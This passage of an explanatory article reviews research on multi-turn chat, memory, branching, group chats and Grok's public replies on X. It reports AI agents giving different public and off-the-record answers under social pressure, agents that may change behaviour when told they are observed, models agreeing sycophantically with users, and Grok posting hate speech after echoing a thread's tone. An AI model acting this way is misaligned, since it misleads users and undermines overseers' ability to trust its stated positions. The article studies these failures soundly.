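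A short visible reply makes most sense when the next step depends on the user. If the right advice about a headache depends on whether the person takes blood thinners, the model should ask about that before listing possible causes, or at least put the question where it's hard to miss. Short replies also suit simple facts and explanations the reader couldn't check, since extra detail in such explanations may increase the reader's confidence more than their understanding.

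Longer replies are worth reading when the details would change what the user does. Even under a strict length limit, the model should include a warning about a drug interaction, a doubt about a source or a step that the user has to verify. If these don't fit, the model should say that its answer is incomplete and offer the rest.

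## Turns, threads and memory

A chatbot's model starts over at every turn with only the input that the product gives it, although the conversation can feel continuous to the user. The earlier turns and stored information in that input make up the interaction context. Its contents depend on how the product organizes conversations.

| Design | What the model receives along with the new message |
|---|---|
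| One continuous thread | The system prompt and all earlier messages and replies |
| Fresh chat | The system prompt |
| Branch | The system prompt, the conversation up to the branching point, and any later turns in that branch |
| Chat with a memory profile | The system prompt, a stored summary of the user, and any earlier turns in that chat |

Products can combine these designs, so a new chat isn't blank if the product adds a memory profile. A branch changes the model's input, unlike a reply thread in a comment section, which mainly organizes what people see.

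In a continuous thread, most of the input is usually the model's own writing. If a user's messages average 50 tokens and the replies average 400, then at the tenth message the model receives 4,100 tokens of conversation. Its earlier replies make up 3,600 of them, including any mistakes it made in the first reply.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when this happens. They took complete instructions from existing tests, split each one into short pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn.

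The 2025 preprint by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gives an example from grade-school math. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours.

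GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and revealed whichever piece of the instruction best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a relevant question would usually get an answer. The researchers didn't tell the tested models that more details were coming. The scoring favored the conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt, but had only one attempt when it received the whole instruction at once.

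The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. As a control, they also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested, out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
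| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces. This is an average of relative losses, so GPT-4.1's fall from 54.6 to 28.6 on captions counts as a 48% loss. With the list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. No model kept more than about two thirds of its score in conversation. The two models that reasoned before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

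The researchers ran every instruction ten times to find out whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or only did them less reliably. If $S$ is the set of scores from those runs, they define

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is therefore how well a model does when a run goes well, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by only 15% but raised unreliability by 112%. For the same instruction, the best and worst conversations differed by about 50 points on average. The models could often still do the task, but a user, who normally sees only one run, couldn't count on it.

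Making text generation less random doesn't solve this. When Laban and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. But in conversations it stayed around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models' replies still vary slightly at zero temperature, and a small difference in an early reply changes the input for every later one.

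The drop in reliability doesn't require many turns, either. In an experiment with 31 instructions, each divided into two to eight pieces, both models were already much less reliable with two pieces.

The simulated user was easier to work with than many real people because it never changed its request and eventually provided everything the model needed. Laban and colleagues therefore expect losses with real users to be larger. But a real user might notice a wrong answer and explain the problem, whereas the simulated user was set up only to add information.

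### Results from newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. The 33% is measured against the single-message list, whereas the 39% was measured against the original instructions. Against the list, the earlier loss would have been about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

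In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found smaller losses on a different kind of task. They split up 750 questions that require several facts to answer, such as one about a film made by the person who voices a certain character. Ten models answered them, in most cases with a system that searched a collection of documents at every turn. Scores measured how closely an answer's words matched the correct one. When the search used everything the user had said so far, splitting the questions lowered scores by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. As in the earlier study, aptitude fell only slightly, by 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47%.

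Rewording mattered more here. Without document search, the models lost 4.0 points in total, including 2.5 that they lost even when the pieces arrived together in one list. Search systems can be even more sensitive to wording. One that matches keywords lost 11.7 points from the rewording, then recovered 5.2 in conversation because it could search again at each turn. Even when the single question and the conversation both turned up every relevant passage, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

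The strongest of the ten models, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on average. Google's Gemma-4-31B started lower but lost only 0.7, although its unreliability nearly doubled. A large average loss is therefore avoidable, and a model's score on complete questions is a poor predictor of how well it will handle a conversation.

Two other tests from 2026 use follow-up questions instead of split instructions. In *ThReadMed-QA*, which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. In *ToolTurns*, which tests models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. These drops are weaker evidence that conversation itself lowers performance, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder. The automated judge in *ToolTurns* also had no access to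 the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down models for reusing information they had legitimately found.

### When a model relies on its own earlier replies

An obvious remedy is to repeat the user's instructions. Laban and colleagues tried two versions of this on four of the tasks. In one, every message restated all the earlier pieces of the instructions. In the other, the conversation ran as usual until a final message restated everything.

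| What the user sent | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each turn repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| A final message repeats everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both remedies helped, but neither restored the original performance. The final message contained all the information in the list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when that message followed a conversation than when it received the list alone. Forgetting what the user said can't easily explain the gap, since the model had just received all of it again. The conversation also contained the model's earlier answers, written before it had all the details.

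Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They used the split math problems but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, leaving the user's messages intact. Accuracy recovered only partly, so the earlier replies can't be the whole cause. In the problems that models now got right, though, the researchers found that the earlier replies had often confused the models. In one case, a detail that the model had invented carried over from turn to turn until it produced a wrong answer. In another, faulty reasoning led the model to decide that the problem was impossible.

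Huang and colleagues also used real conversations from two public collections. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the users' later messages with different amounts of the conversation history. GPT-5 then compared these answers with the ones the models gave when they had the full history.

| What the model received besides the new message | Quality compared with the full conversation |
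|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the previous message and reply | Often about the same |
| Only the user's messages | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

Much of the history was unnecessary because 36.4% of later messages made sense by themselves. Summaries also shortened the models' answers by about 25%, since models that could see their full earlier replies tended to repeat them. But some replies have to stay in the history. If a user asks for references and then complains that the second one doesn't work, the model needs the original list to identify it.

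The researchers next looked for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies. In one example, a user asks for code that groups data with one method and then asks for another, but the model keeps a setting that suited only the first. An automated check found carried-over material in 104 of 729 replies, spread across 59 of 150 conversations.

To test whether the length of the conversation caused the problems, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared. In one new answer, GPT-5.2 called its earlier replies "unrelated garbage text" and apologized for them.

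This is good evidence that the errors came from the content of the replies, but weaker evidence that length is harmless. The check covered only carried-over errors, and a model can't copy a faulty setting from a Wikipedia passage. The researchers also don't report how many of the 96 problems would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

When a conversation goes wrong, Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarize all the requests and starting a new chat with that summary, according to The Decoder. The summary resembles the single-message list, which models handled almost as well as the original instruction. Users should check it before starting the new chat, though, because the model may include details it invented among their requests.

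### Memory profiles and agreement

Context can also make a model more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in a single thread. Participants sent an average of 90 queries each, and the average conversation reached about 34,000 tokens.

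The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, forum users had decided that the person was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

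Each model answered under three conditions: without context, after a participant's conversation, and with a memory profile that the researchers made by summarizing that conversation. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
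| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a summary of the conversation had a much larger effect than the conversation itself. But the summary came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user. To separate the two, a researcher would have to test the same profile with and without the instruction. Commercial products may also build and use their profiles differently.

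The study also examined whether models adjust political explanations to a user's views. Participants rated how closely explanations of policies on topics such as immigration and taxes matched their politics. Giving the model the conversation as context made no significant difference on average. But when the model could accurately infer a participant's views, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it inferred nothing. It apparently takes less information about a user for a model to agree with their account of a quarrel than to match their politics.

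Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose work on rating data appears earlier, ran a more controlled test with 14 models and invented users. Each user made a claim, and the researchers varied only what came before the claim. They counted agreement as inappropriate when the model should have corrected or qualified the claim.

| Context before the claim | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
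| A profile of that user | +6.97 |
| A profile of someone else | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of math, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens that include a user's personal conversations | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then the technical questions | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then that user's conversations | +3.53 |

A one-paragraph profile increased agreement, while a much longer technical conversation slightly reduced it. A profile of the wrong person did little, so merely having a profile in the input doesn't explain the effect. Putting a long conversation between the profile and the claim weakened the profile's effect. The content of the context therefore matters more than its length, and a product can't prevent this kind of sycophancy just by keeping conversations short.

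Jain and colleagues found an exception when they gave the models long synthetic chats made up of factual questions and writing tasks, with no information about the participants. These chats increased sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Their length might be responsible, but so might their content, since hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant does whatever the user asks could encourage a model to go along with the next request. Nobody has tested that explanation. Long contexts can also make a model produce gibberish. Llama 4 Scout did this so often that the researchers had to exclude 55% of the synthetic chats and 38% of the participants' conversations from its results.

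Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but its size differed. Jain and colleagues used real people's histories, told the models to personalize, and chose only cases where the user was in the wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used profiles from synthetic users and a broader set of claims. In their study, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. GPT 5.1's result in Jain and colleagues' study likewise suggests that a model can receive personal information without becoming much more agreeable.

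A model that resists profiles may still flatter users in long conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked models for undesirable behavior in opening replies and in continuations of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on the opening replies but 11th and 14th on the continuations, mainly because they flattered users and spoke as if they were human far more often. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on the opening replies and fifth on the continuations. A company that tests only first replies could miss a drop like that of the two older models.

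Memory is still useful when the user's situation affects the answer, as with a food allergy or a preferred programming language. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles, or summarizing them differently, when a task calls for correction. A product could include the allergy when someone asks for a recipe but leave out the profile when they ask whether they were wrong to shout at a roommate. The product would need to tell these kinds of requests apart, and some requests are both.

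### Branching conversations

Users can also control the context with branches. They can explore a side question in a branch, then return to the main conversation without leaving the digression in the model's input.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) tested how digressions affect GPT-4's answers, using 30 invented software problems. In each, a developer described a problem over five or six turns, discussed three unrelated topics for three turns each, and then asked a final question about the original problem. For example, a developer with a slow database might discuss which framework to use for the website before returning to the database. GPT-4 answered the final question either with the whole conversation in its context or with the digressions kept out of it in separate branches.

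| | One thread | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the context | 31 | 13 |
| Overall quality (1–10) | 8.46 | 8.67 |
| Focus | 8.70 | 9.10 |
| Use of relevant earlier discussion | 7.37 | 7.87 |
| Accuracy | 9.03 | 9.07 (difference not significant) |

Branching made the context 58% smaller, but the researchers had guaranteed that result by putting 18 deliberately distracting messages in each conversation, and branching removed exactly those messages. Quality improved by 2.5%, mostly because the answers were more focused. Branching helped in 20 of the 30 scenarios, made no difference in nine and did slightly worse in one.

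In one of the scenarios where branching helped most, a small team wanted a simple first step for tidying up 600 lines of code. When the whole conversation was in one thread, GPT-4 also discussed moving to a different database and adding live notifications, which had come up only in the digressions. Branching made little difference when the final question was simple or repeated the necessary details.

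GPT-4 also judged the answers, so the small improvement partly reflects its own preferences. The digressions were irrelevant by design, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a side discussion produces something useful. Users can copy selected messages from a branch back into the main conversation, but they have to decide which ones matter.

*Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether people would use branches in everyday work. Its system, CanvasConvo, shows a conversation both as an ordinary chat and as a map, and lets users start a branch from any message. Twenty-four people, most of them experienced with chatbots, used it for five days.

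Participants created 79 branches, an average of 3.3 per person, across 165 conversations. Some of this was prompted by a required practice task that encouraged branching. People used branches to split up event planning, for instance, or to reuse a prompt with different assumptions about how much time they had each day. Chat was still the main way they used the system, accounting for 47% of recorded actions compared with 28% for the map. Participants found the map most useful for long projects, and some went back to scrolling out of habit.

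Some participants weren't sure what context a branch carried over. "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know," one said. A user might wrongly assume that the model has received a correction made in another branch, or that an error carried into the current branch is no longer in its context. An interface could prevent these mistakes by listing which messages the model will receive.

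Participants also wanted a way to merge two branches. Merging would bring back some of the problem that branching solves, because the model would again receive ideas from both. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure the quality of the replies, so it shows how people used branches but not whether their work improved.

### Rewarding the next reply or the whole conversation

Many of these failures begin when a model answers too early instead of asking for missing information. Standard RLHF may encourage this by scoring one reply at a time. A complete answer based on a guess can look more helpful than a question because the rater doesn't see what happens next.

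Suppose someone asks for a weekend itinerary but doesn't mention a budget. The model can guess the budget and write a plan, or it can ask. A rater who sees only the next reply scores the plan 0.7 and the question 0.3. Under the formula from the first section, with $\beta = 0.1$, training on that gap would divide the odds of asking by about 55.

Now suppose the reward depends on whether the user ends up with a suitable plan. The model guesses correctly 40% of the time. When it guesses wrong, it recovers after a correction only half the time. The value of guessing is then

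$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70.$$

If asking leads to a suitable plan 90% of the time, and the extra turn subtracts 0.05 from the value to the user, asking has a value of 0.85. The same formula would now multiply the odds of asking by about 4.5.

A reward for the whole conversation doesn't always favor clarifying questions. In this invented example, guessing is better if the model guesses right more than 70% of the time. It is also better if the model recovers from 90% of its wrong guesses, which raises the value of guessing to 0.94. Clarifying questions are therefore valuable partly because models have difficulty recovering from early mistakes.

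*CollabLLM* (2025) turns this idea into a training method. For each possible reply, it simulates how the conversation might continue and scores the complete conversation against the user's goal. In simplified notation, the reward for a reply $m$ is

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \mid m}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right],$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a possible continuation, $g$ is the user's goal, and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. The expectation is an average over the continuations that might follow the reply. A question can earn a high reward this way even though it contains no answer, because it leads to better answers later.

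Next-reply rewards may have caused the premature answers in Laban and colleagues' experiment, but this is an inference, since the experiment used finished models and didn't compare training methods. A researcher could test it by training two copies of one model, rewarding only the next reply in one and the whole conversation in the other, and then giving both the split instructions.

Whole-conversation rewards also depend on how the simulated users behave. If they patiently answer every question, the reward understates the burden of answering, and a model trained with them may ask too many questions, as Cursor's coding model did with real users. A developer can reduce the reward for each extra turn, but the right penalty varies by task, since someone planning a honeymoon may welcome five questions and someone converting cups to grams probably wants none.

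## Public, group and private exchange

So far, one user has supplied the context in a model's input. When several people share a chat, the model also has to work out who is speaking, whom to answer and what each person is allowed to know. When its replies are public, strangers can react to them, correct them or ignore them. Developers still design most assistants for one person talking in private.

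### One user role and one score

The assumption of a single user begins with the chat template, which turns a conversation into one text for the model and labels each message with its source. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that standard templates give all human input the same label, "user".

Suppose Maya asks an assistant to book dinner for Friday and mentions that she is allergic to nuts. Tom then writes, "Make it Saturday, and order me the satay." If the product labels both messages "user," they appear to come from one person who changed the date and forgot about an allergy. A developer can add names to the messages, but the model must still attribute the allergy to Maya and account for the possibility that Tom doesn't have the right to move her booking.

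Developers also train a model to treat the conversation as a single context and write the best reply for one user. Preference training then usually reduces people's judgments to one score, which doesn't represent the different goals of several people.

With several people, someone has to decide how to combine their interests. For example, three friends might want a plan for the weekend. Plan A is worth 0.9 to two of them but only 0.1 to the third, who can't afford it. Plan B is worth 0.6 to each. The averages are 0.63 for A and 0.60 for B. Under the formula from the first section, with $\beta$ at 0.1, training with a reward based on the average would multiply the odds of A over B by about 1.4. A reward based on the least satisfied person would divide those odds by about 150.

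An ordinary feedback button records one person's opinion, so it doesn't offer a choice between these rules. If one of the two happy friends gives plan A a thumbs up, the third friend's objection never reaches the reward model.

### What goes wrong when people share an assistant

Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but came to involve other people. They identified 118 risks and sorted them into five groups.

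| Problem | Example from the reviewed studies |
|---|---|
| Following the conversation | The assistant repeats an answer that another participant has already given |
| Keeping information apart | A shared voice assistant reveals one person's secret to the next person who asks |
| Combining people's needs | A group itinerary leaves out one traveler's preferences |
| Recognizing authority | The assistant follows an instruction from someone with less authority than another participant |
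| Effects on relationships | Someone reads another person's prompts about a disagreement and confronts them |

About 80% of the risks had empirical support from the study that reported them, and the others rested on argument. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks (27%). They had proposed a response to another 70 and suggested nothing for the remaining 16, so they had identified problems faster than they had tested solutions. These figures don't measure how often shared assistants fail, because the reviewers excluded studies that didn't establish a specific risk.

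Sharing can also happen without the users' knowledge. In one case, two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but the sessions shared a cache (temporary storage) that didn't distinguish between them. A voice assistant can mistake someone nearby for its user and act on what that person says.

In a group chat, a privacy mistake exposes information to several people at once. One reviewed study found that models also leaked more private information in group chats than in comparable one-to-one chats.

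A product can reduce this risk by withholding the information from the model. When ChatGPT had group chats, OpenAI said that the chats didn't use people's personal memories or create new ones, according to PhoneArena's *This ChatGPT update could change how your group chats work*. Leaving a stored fact out of a model's input prevents the model from revealing it, but also from using it to help the person it's about.

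*MuPPET* (2026), a privacy test for assistants in group conversations, examines the riskier design. Its system prompt assigns the assistant to one member of a group and provides stored information about that person and a separate memory of the group. The assistant must then decide which facts about that person it can mention in front of the others.

In a group chat, a conversational AI has to decide when to speak and when to stay silent. Every message in a private chat calls for a reply, but people in a group often talk to each other. *GroupGPT* (2026) describes the task as three decisions: what to say, when to step in and whom to answer. Developers have little public data for teaching these decisions because few organizations release large collections of group chats, partly for privacy reasons.

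ChatGPT's group chats kept part of the single-user design. For each reply, OpenAI chose a model from those available to the person ChatGPT was answering, and counted the reply towards that person's usage limit. Two people with different subscriptions could therefore ask the same question in the same chat and get answers from different models.

OpenAI says existing group chats will remain readable after they close to new messages, but the company is still developing shared uses of ChatGPT. In September 2026 it introduced Space, where people and AI can edit the same documents (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*). ChatGPT is also coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams (Holt, 2026, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*). Moving from a chat to a document may make it easier to see who wrote what, but an assistant that receives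 conflicting comments from two colleagues still has to determine whose instruction to follow.

### Public and off-the-record answers

Other people's presence could also affect what a model says. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, tested this in 750 debates between AI agents. In each debate, two agents running on the same model discussed a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. The three scenarios involved deciding on a promotion, endorsing a bill and submitting a research manuscript.

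At every turn, an agent gave a public answer, which the other agent could read, and an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential. The agent had the same role, information and public history for both. Only the public answer became part of the debate.

The researchers compared five conditions. In the baseline, the agents had only their roles. Two others added information about the agents' relationship, either its past or its expected future, that gave one agent a reason to agree openly with the other, such as an upcoming grant application that would benefit from the publication. In the last two, the added information instead supported the position that each agent's role already favored. The prompts never told the agents to agree, persuade each other or reach a consensus.

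The table shows how often the targeted agent took one side in public and the other off the record.

| Model | Baseline | Pressure from the past | Pressure from the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37% | 8% |
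| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| GLM-5 | 5% | 83% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Average | 3% | 46% | 34% |

Across both kinds of pressure, the public and private answers differed 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% in the baseline. The gap appeared when open disagreement had a social downside or open agreement had a benefit. An audience alone does not explain it, because the other agent could read the public answers in every condition. Extra social information does not explain it either, because the two answers differed only 0.5% of the time when that information supported the agent's own position.

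The individual percentages are less precise than they look. Each is based on 75 pairs of answers, but those pairs come from only 15 debates, and an agent that gives way in one round may well do so in the next. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between models. These differences also show that giving a language model a social role doesn't inevitably lead to this behavior.

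The agents' explanations changed less than their declared positions. After removing the declarations, the researchers used another model to check whether each public explanation contradicted its off-the-record counterpart. The contradiction rate rose from 2.1% in the baseline to 19.4% under pressure. In one promotion debate, the agent said off the record that it had publicly sided with the committee partly out of respect for its sponsor's influence, but still thought the evidence for the promotion was insufficient.

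Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues reject the idea that the confidential answer shows what the model really believes, because the model writes both answers for a particular audience. The word "confidential" may lead a model to write the kind of thing people say in confidence. A model playing a junior researcher could also give that character private doubts only because they make the role convincing.

The public answers aren't necessarily sycophantic either. The debates had no correct decision to compare them with, and deferring to a colleague can be reasonable. But an assistant that recommends a promotion in front of a manager and advises against it in private gives its users inconsistent advice. A company that plans to put an assistant in workplace chats should test it in conversations between people of different rank who have something at stake. Tests with one anonymous user would probably miss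 this inconsistency.

### Does an audience make replies longer?

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, studied style instead of opinions. They ran 100 debates among four GPT-5.2 agents on whether AI has consciousness. The agents' instructions differed only in how they described observation. Depending on the condition, they told the agents that university researchers, unspecified people, an automated system or nobody was monitoring and evaluating the debate. In the remaining condition, the debate was intended for university researchers who weren't actively observing or evaluating the agents.

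Messages written for this audience averaged 1,239 characters, compared with averages of 1,198 to 1,208 in the other four conditions. The difference is statistically clear but only about 3%, or a few extra words per message, which few readers would notice in a chat product.

The claim in the paper's title is based more on a second measure, the variety of vocabulary. In every condition, the agents used a wider range of words by the end of the debate than at the start. The increase was 24.9% when university researchers were monitoring them, 20.6% when nobody was and 17.7% with the audience that wasn't evaluating them. Only the difference between 24.9% and 17.7% was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that monitoring changed the agents' vocabulary compared with no monitoring.

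It also covers one model and one topic, and the topic makes the results harder to generalize. Agents discussing whether AI is conscious may respond unusually to a notice that researchers are studying how the agents represent their own nature. The same experiment on train timetables or tax advice might show no difference.

### How people receive Grok's public replies

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's assistant, in a thread, and it replies there publicly. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 of these threads from March to early October 2025, containing about 1.1 million posts.

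The most common topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, Turkish–Kurdish relations and vaccine safety. People often asked Grok to act as a judge. One user, for example, asked which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose for president based on competence and credibility, and Grok picked one.

Other users responded less to Grok than to people. This comparison excludes the first post in each thread, which usually attracts far more attention than the replies.

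| Average per post | People | Grok | Difference in averages | Estimated difference within a thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 | −29% | −8.3% |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 | −43% | −37.5% |

The last column adjusts for the popularity of each thread. Migliarini and colleagues fitted the model

$$\log(y+1) = b_0 + b_1 G + u_{\text{thread}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the number of likes or replies, $G$ is 1 for Grok and 0 for a person, $u_{\text{thread}}$ captures how much attention the whole thread received, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. For replies, $b_1$ was −0.470, and $\exp(-0.470)$ is 0.625, which gives the 37.5% reduction.

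Strictly speaking, the reduction applies to the count plus one, which hardly matters for posts with hundreds of likes but does matter for small counts. If a typical human post in a thread gets one reply, the formula predicts $2 \times 0.625 - 1 = 0.25$ replies for Grok, which is 75% fewer.

The sampling method may also exaggerate the gap in replies. The researchers started from a reply by Grok and worked back through the posts above it. Every human post found this way has at least one reply, the next post in the chain, while the Grok reply at the bottom may have none. A fairer comparison would start from randomly chosen human and Grok replies and count the replies to each.

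Even if the gap was measured accurately, it wouldn't show that Grok's replies were worse. Someone who asks for the date of an event and gets it has no reason to continue the conversation. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity also make people less inclined to show approval, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Why the average is so much higher than the median

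*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, which suggests a much smaller audience than an average of 38.8 likes does.

Both results can be true, even of the same sample, because a few posts on X receive most of the attention. If 99 replies get no likes and one gets 3,880, the average is 38.8 and the median is zero. The samples may also differ. Migliarini and colleagues removed very short threads and warn that their method may favor active or controversial discussions.

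The median better describes an ordinary reply, because the rare replies that reach a large audience raise the average. A model trained on likes would learn mostly from those rare replies.

Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may work more like a private resource than a public one. About 80% of requests were replies within existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see them. More than three quarters of the people in the sample asked Grok something only once. Politics was the most common topic, at 38% of exchanges, followed by entertainment at 35.5%, though an exchange could count towards both.

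Public visibility doesn't guarantee quick correction, either. Users on X can write corrections called Community Notes, which appear on a post once contributors with different rating histories find them helpful. Among the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about, 4.9% received a note, and most notes never became visible. The first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Grok usually answered within three minutes of a request.

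In 85.7% of the cases where a helpful note eventually appeared, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note was visible. Those users received an answer while it could still influence what they believed or shared, but nobody had checked it. Bobek and colleagues cite another study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time. Posts that received more requests to Grok weren't significantly more likely to get a helpful note, so there is no sign that the requests alerted note writers.

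### Hostility towards corrections

Asking Grok may make it easier to challenge a false claim. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok, across five subjects including vaccines, climate change and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the corrector, while none of the corrections involving Grok had.

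A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Grok may not be the cause. People who ask Grok for help may be more cautious or choose calmer threads. The Grok group also included people who only asked it whether a claim was true, which is less confrontational than telling a stranger they are wrong. A human correction phrased as a question might also attract fewer insults.

Another difficulty is that the study included only corrections that had received at least one reply. For someone who tagged Grok, Grok's own answer could meet this requirement, whereas a human correction needed a response from someone else. Some corrections in the Grok group may therefore have received no human response, friendly or hostile. Given how few people react to a typical Grok reply, this could explain a good part of the difference.

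The study also counted only attacks on the person making the correction. Angry users may have insulted Grok instead, which would still spare the person who asked. Nor does a lack of insults mean that anyone accepted the correction. An experiment could settle much of this by randomly posting the same correction either under a person's name or as a reply from Grok, then recording attacks, total replies and whether the original author changed or deleted the claim.

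### The July 2025 Grok incident

A public thread can also influence the model, because earlier posts become part of its input. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on X. xAI later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

According to xAI, a code update late on 7 July accidentally added old instructions to the version of Grok that replies on X, and they were active for 16 hours. The company experimented with the instructions and identified three that were responsible. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

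xAI said these instructions led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases in order to engage the user. They also made it reinforce views that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. In particular, the instruction to match a post's tone and context made Grok give priority to earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing.

Format can affect a model through its context. In a private chat, a model told to match the tone would match its one user's. In a public thread, it can pick up the tone of people who never addressed it. Each hostile reply it posts then joins the thread, where it can influence the next one. An instruction that makes an assistant pleasant in a friendly conversation can therefore make it abusive in a hateful thread.

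xAI is the only source for the details of these tests, and it had an interest in blaming old code. Other changes may have contributed. Over the preceding holiday weekend, the company had updated Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. That line isn't among the three that xAI later blamed. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it gathers from other sources probably played a role as well.

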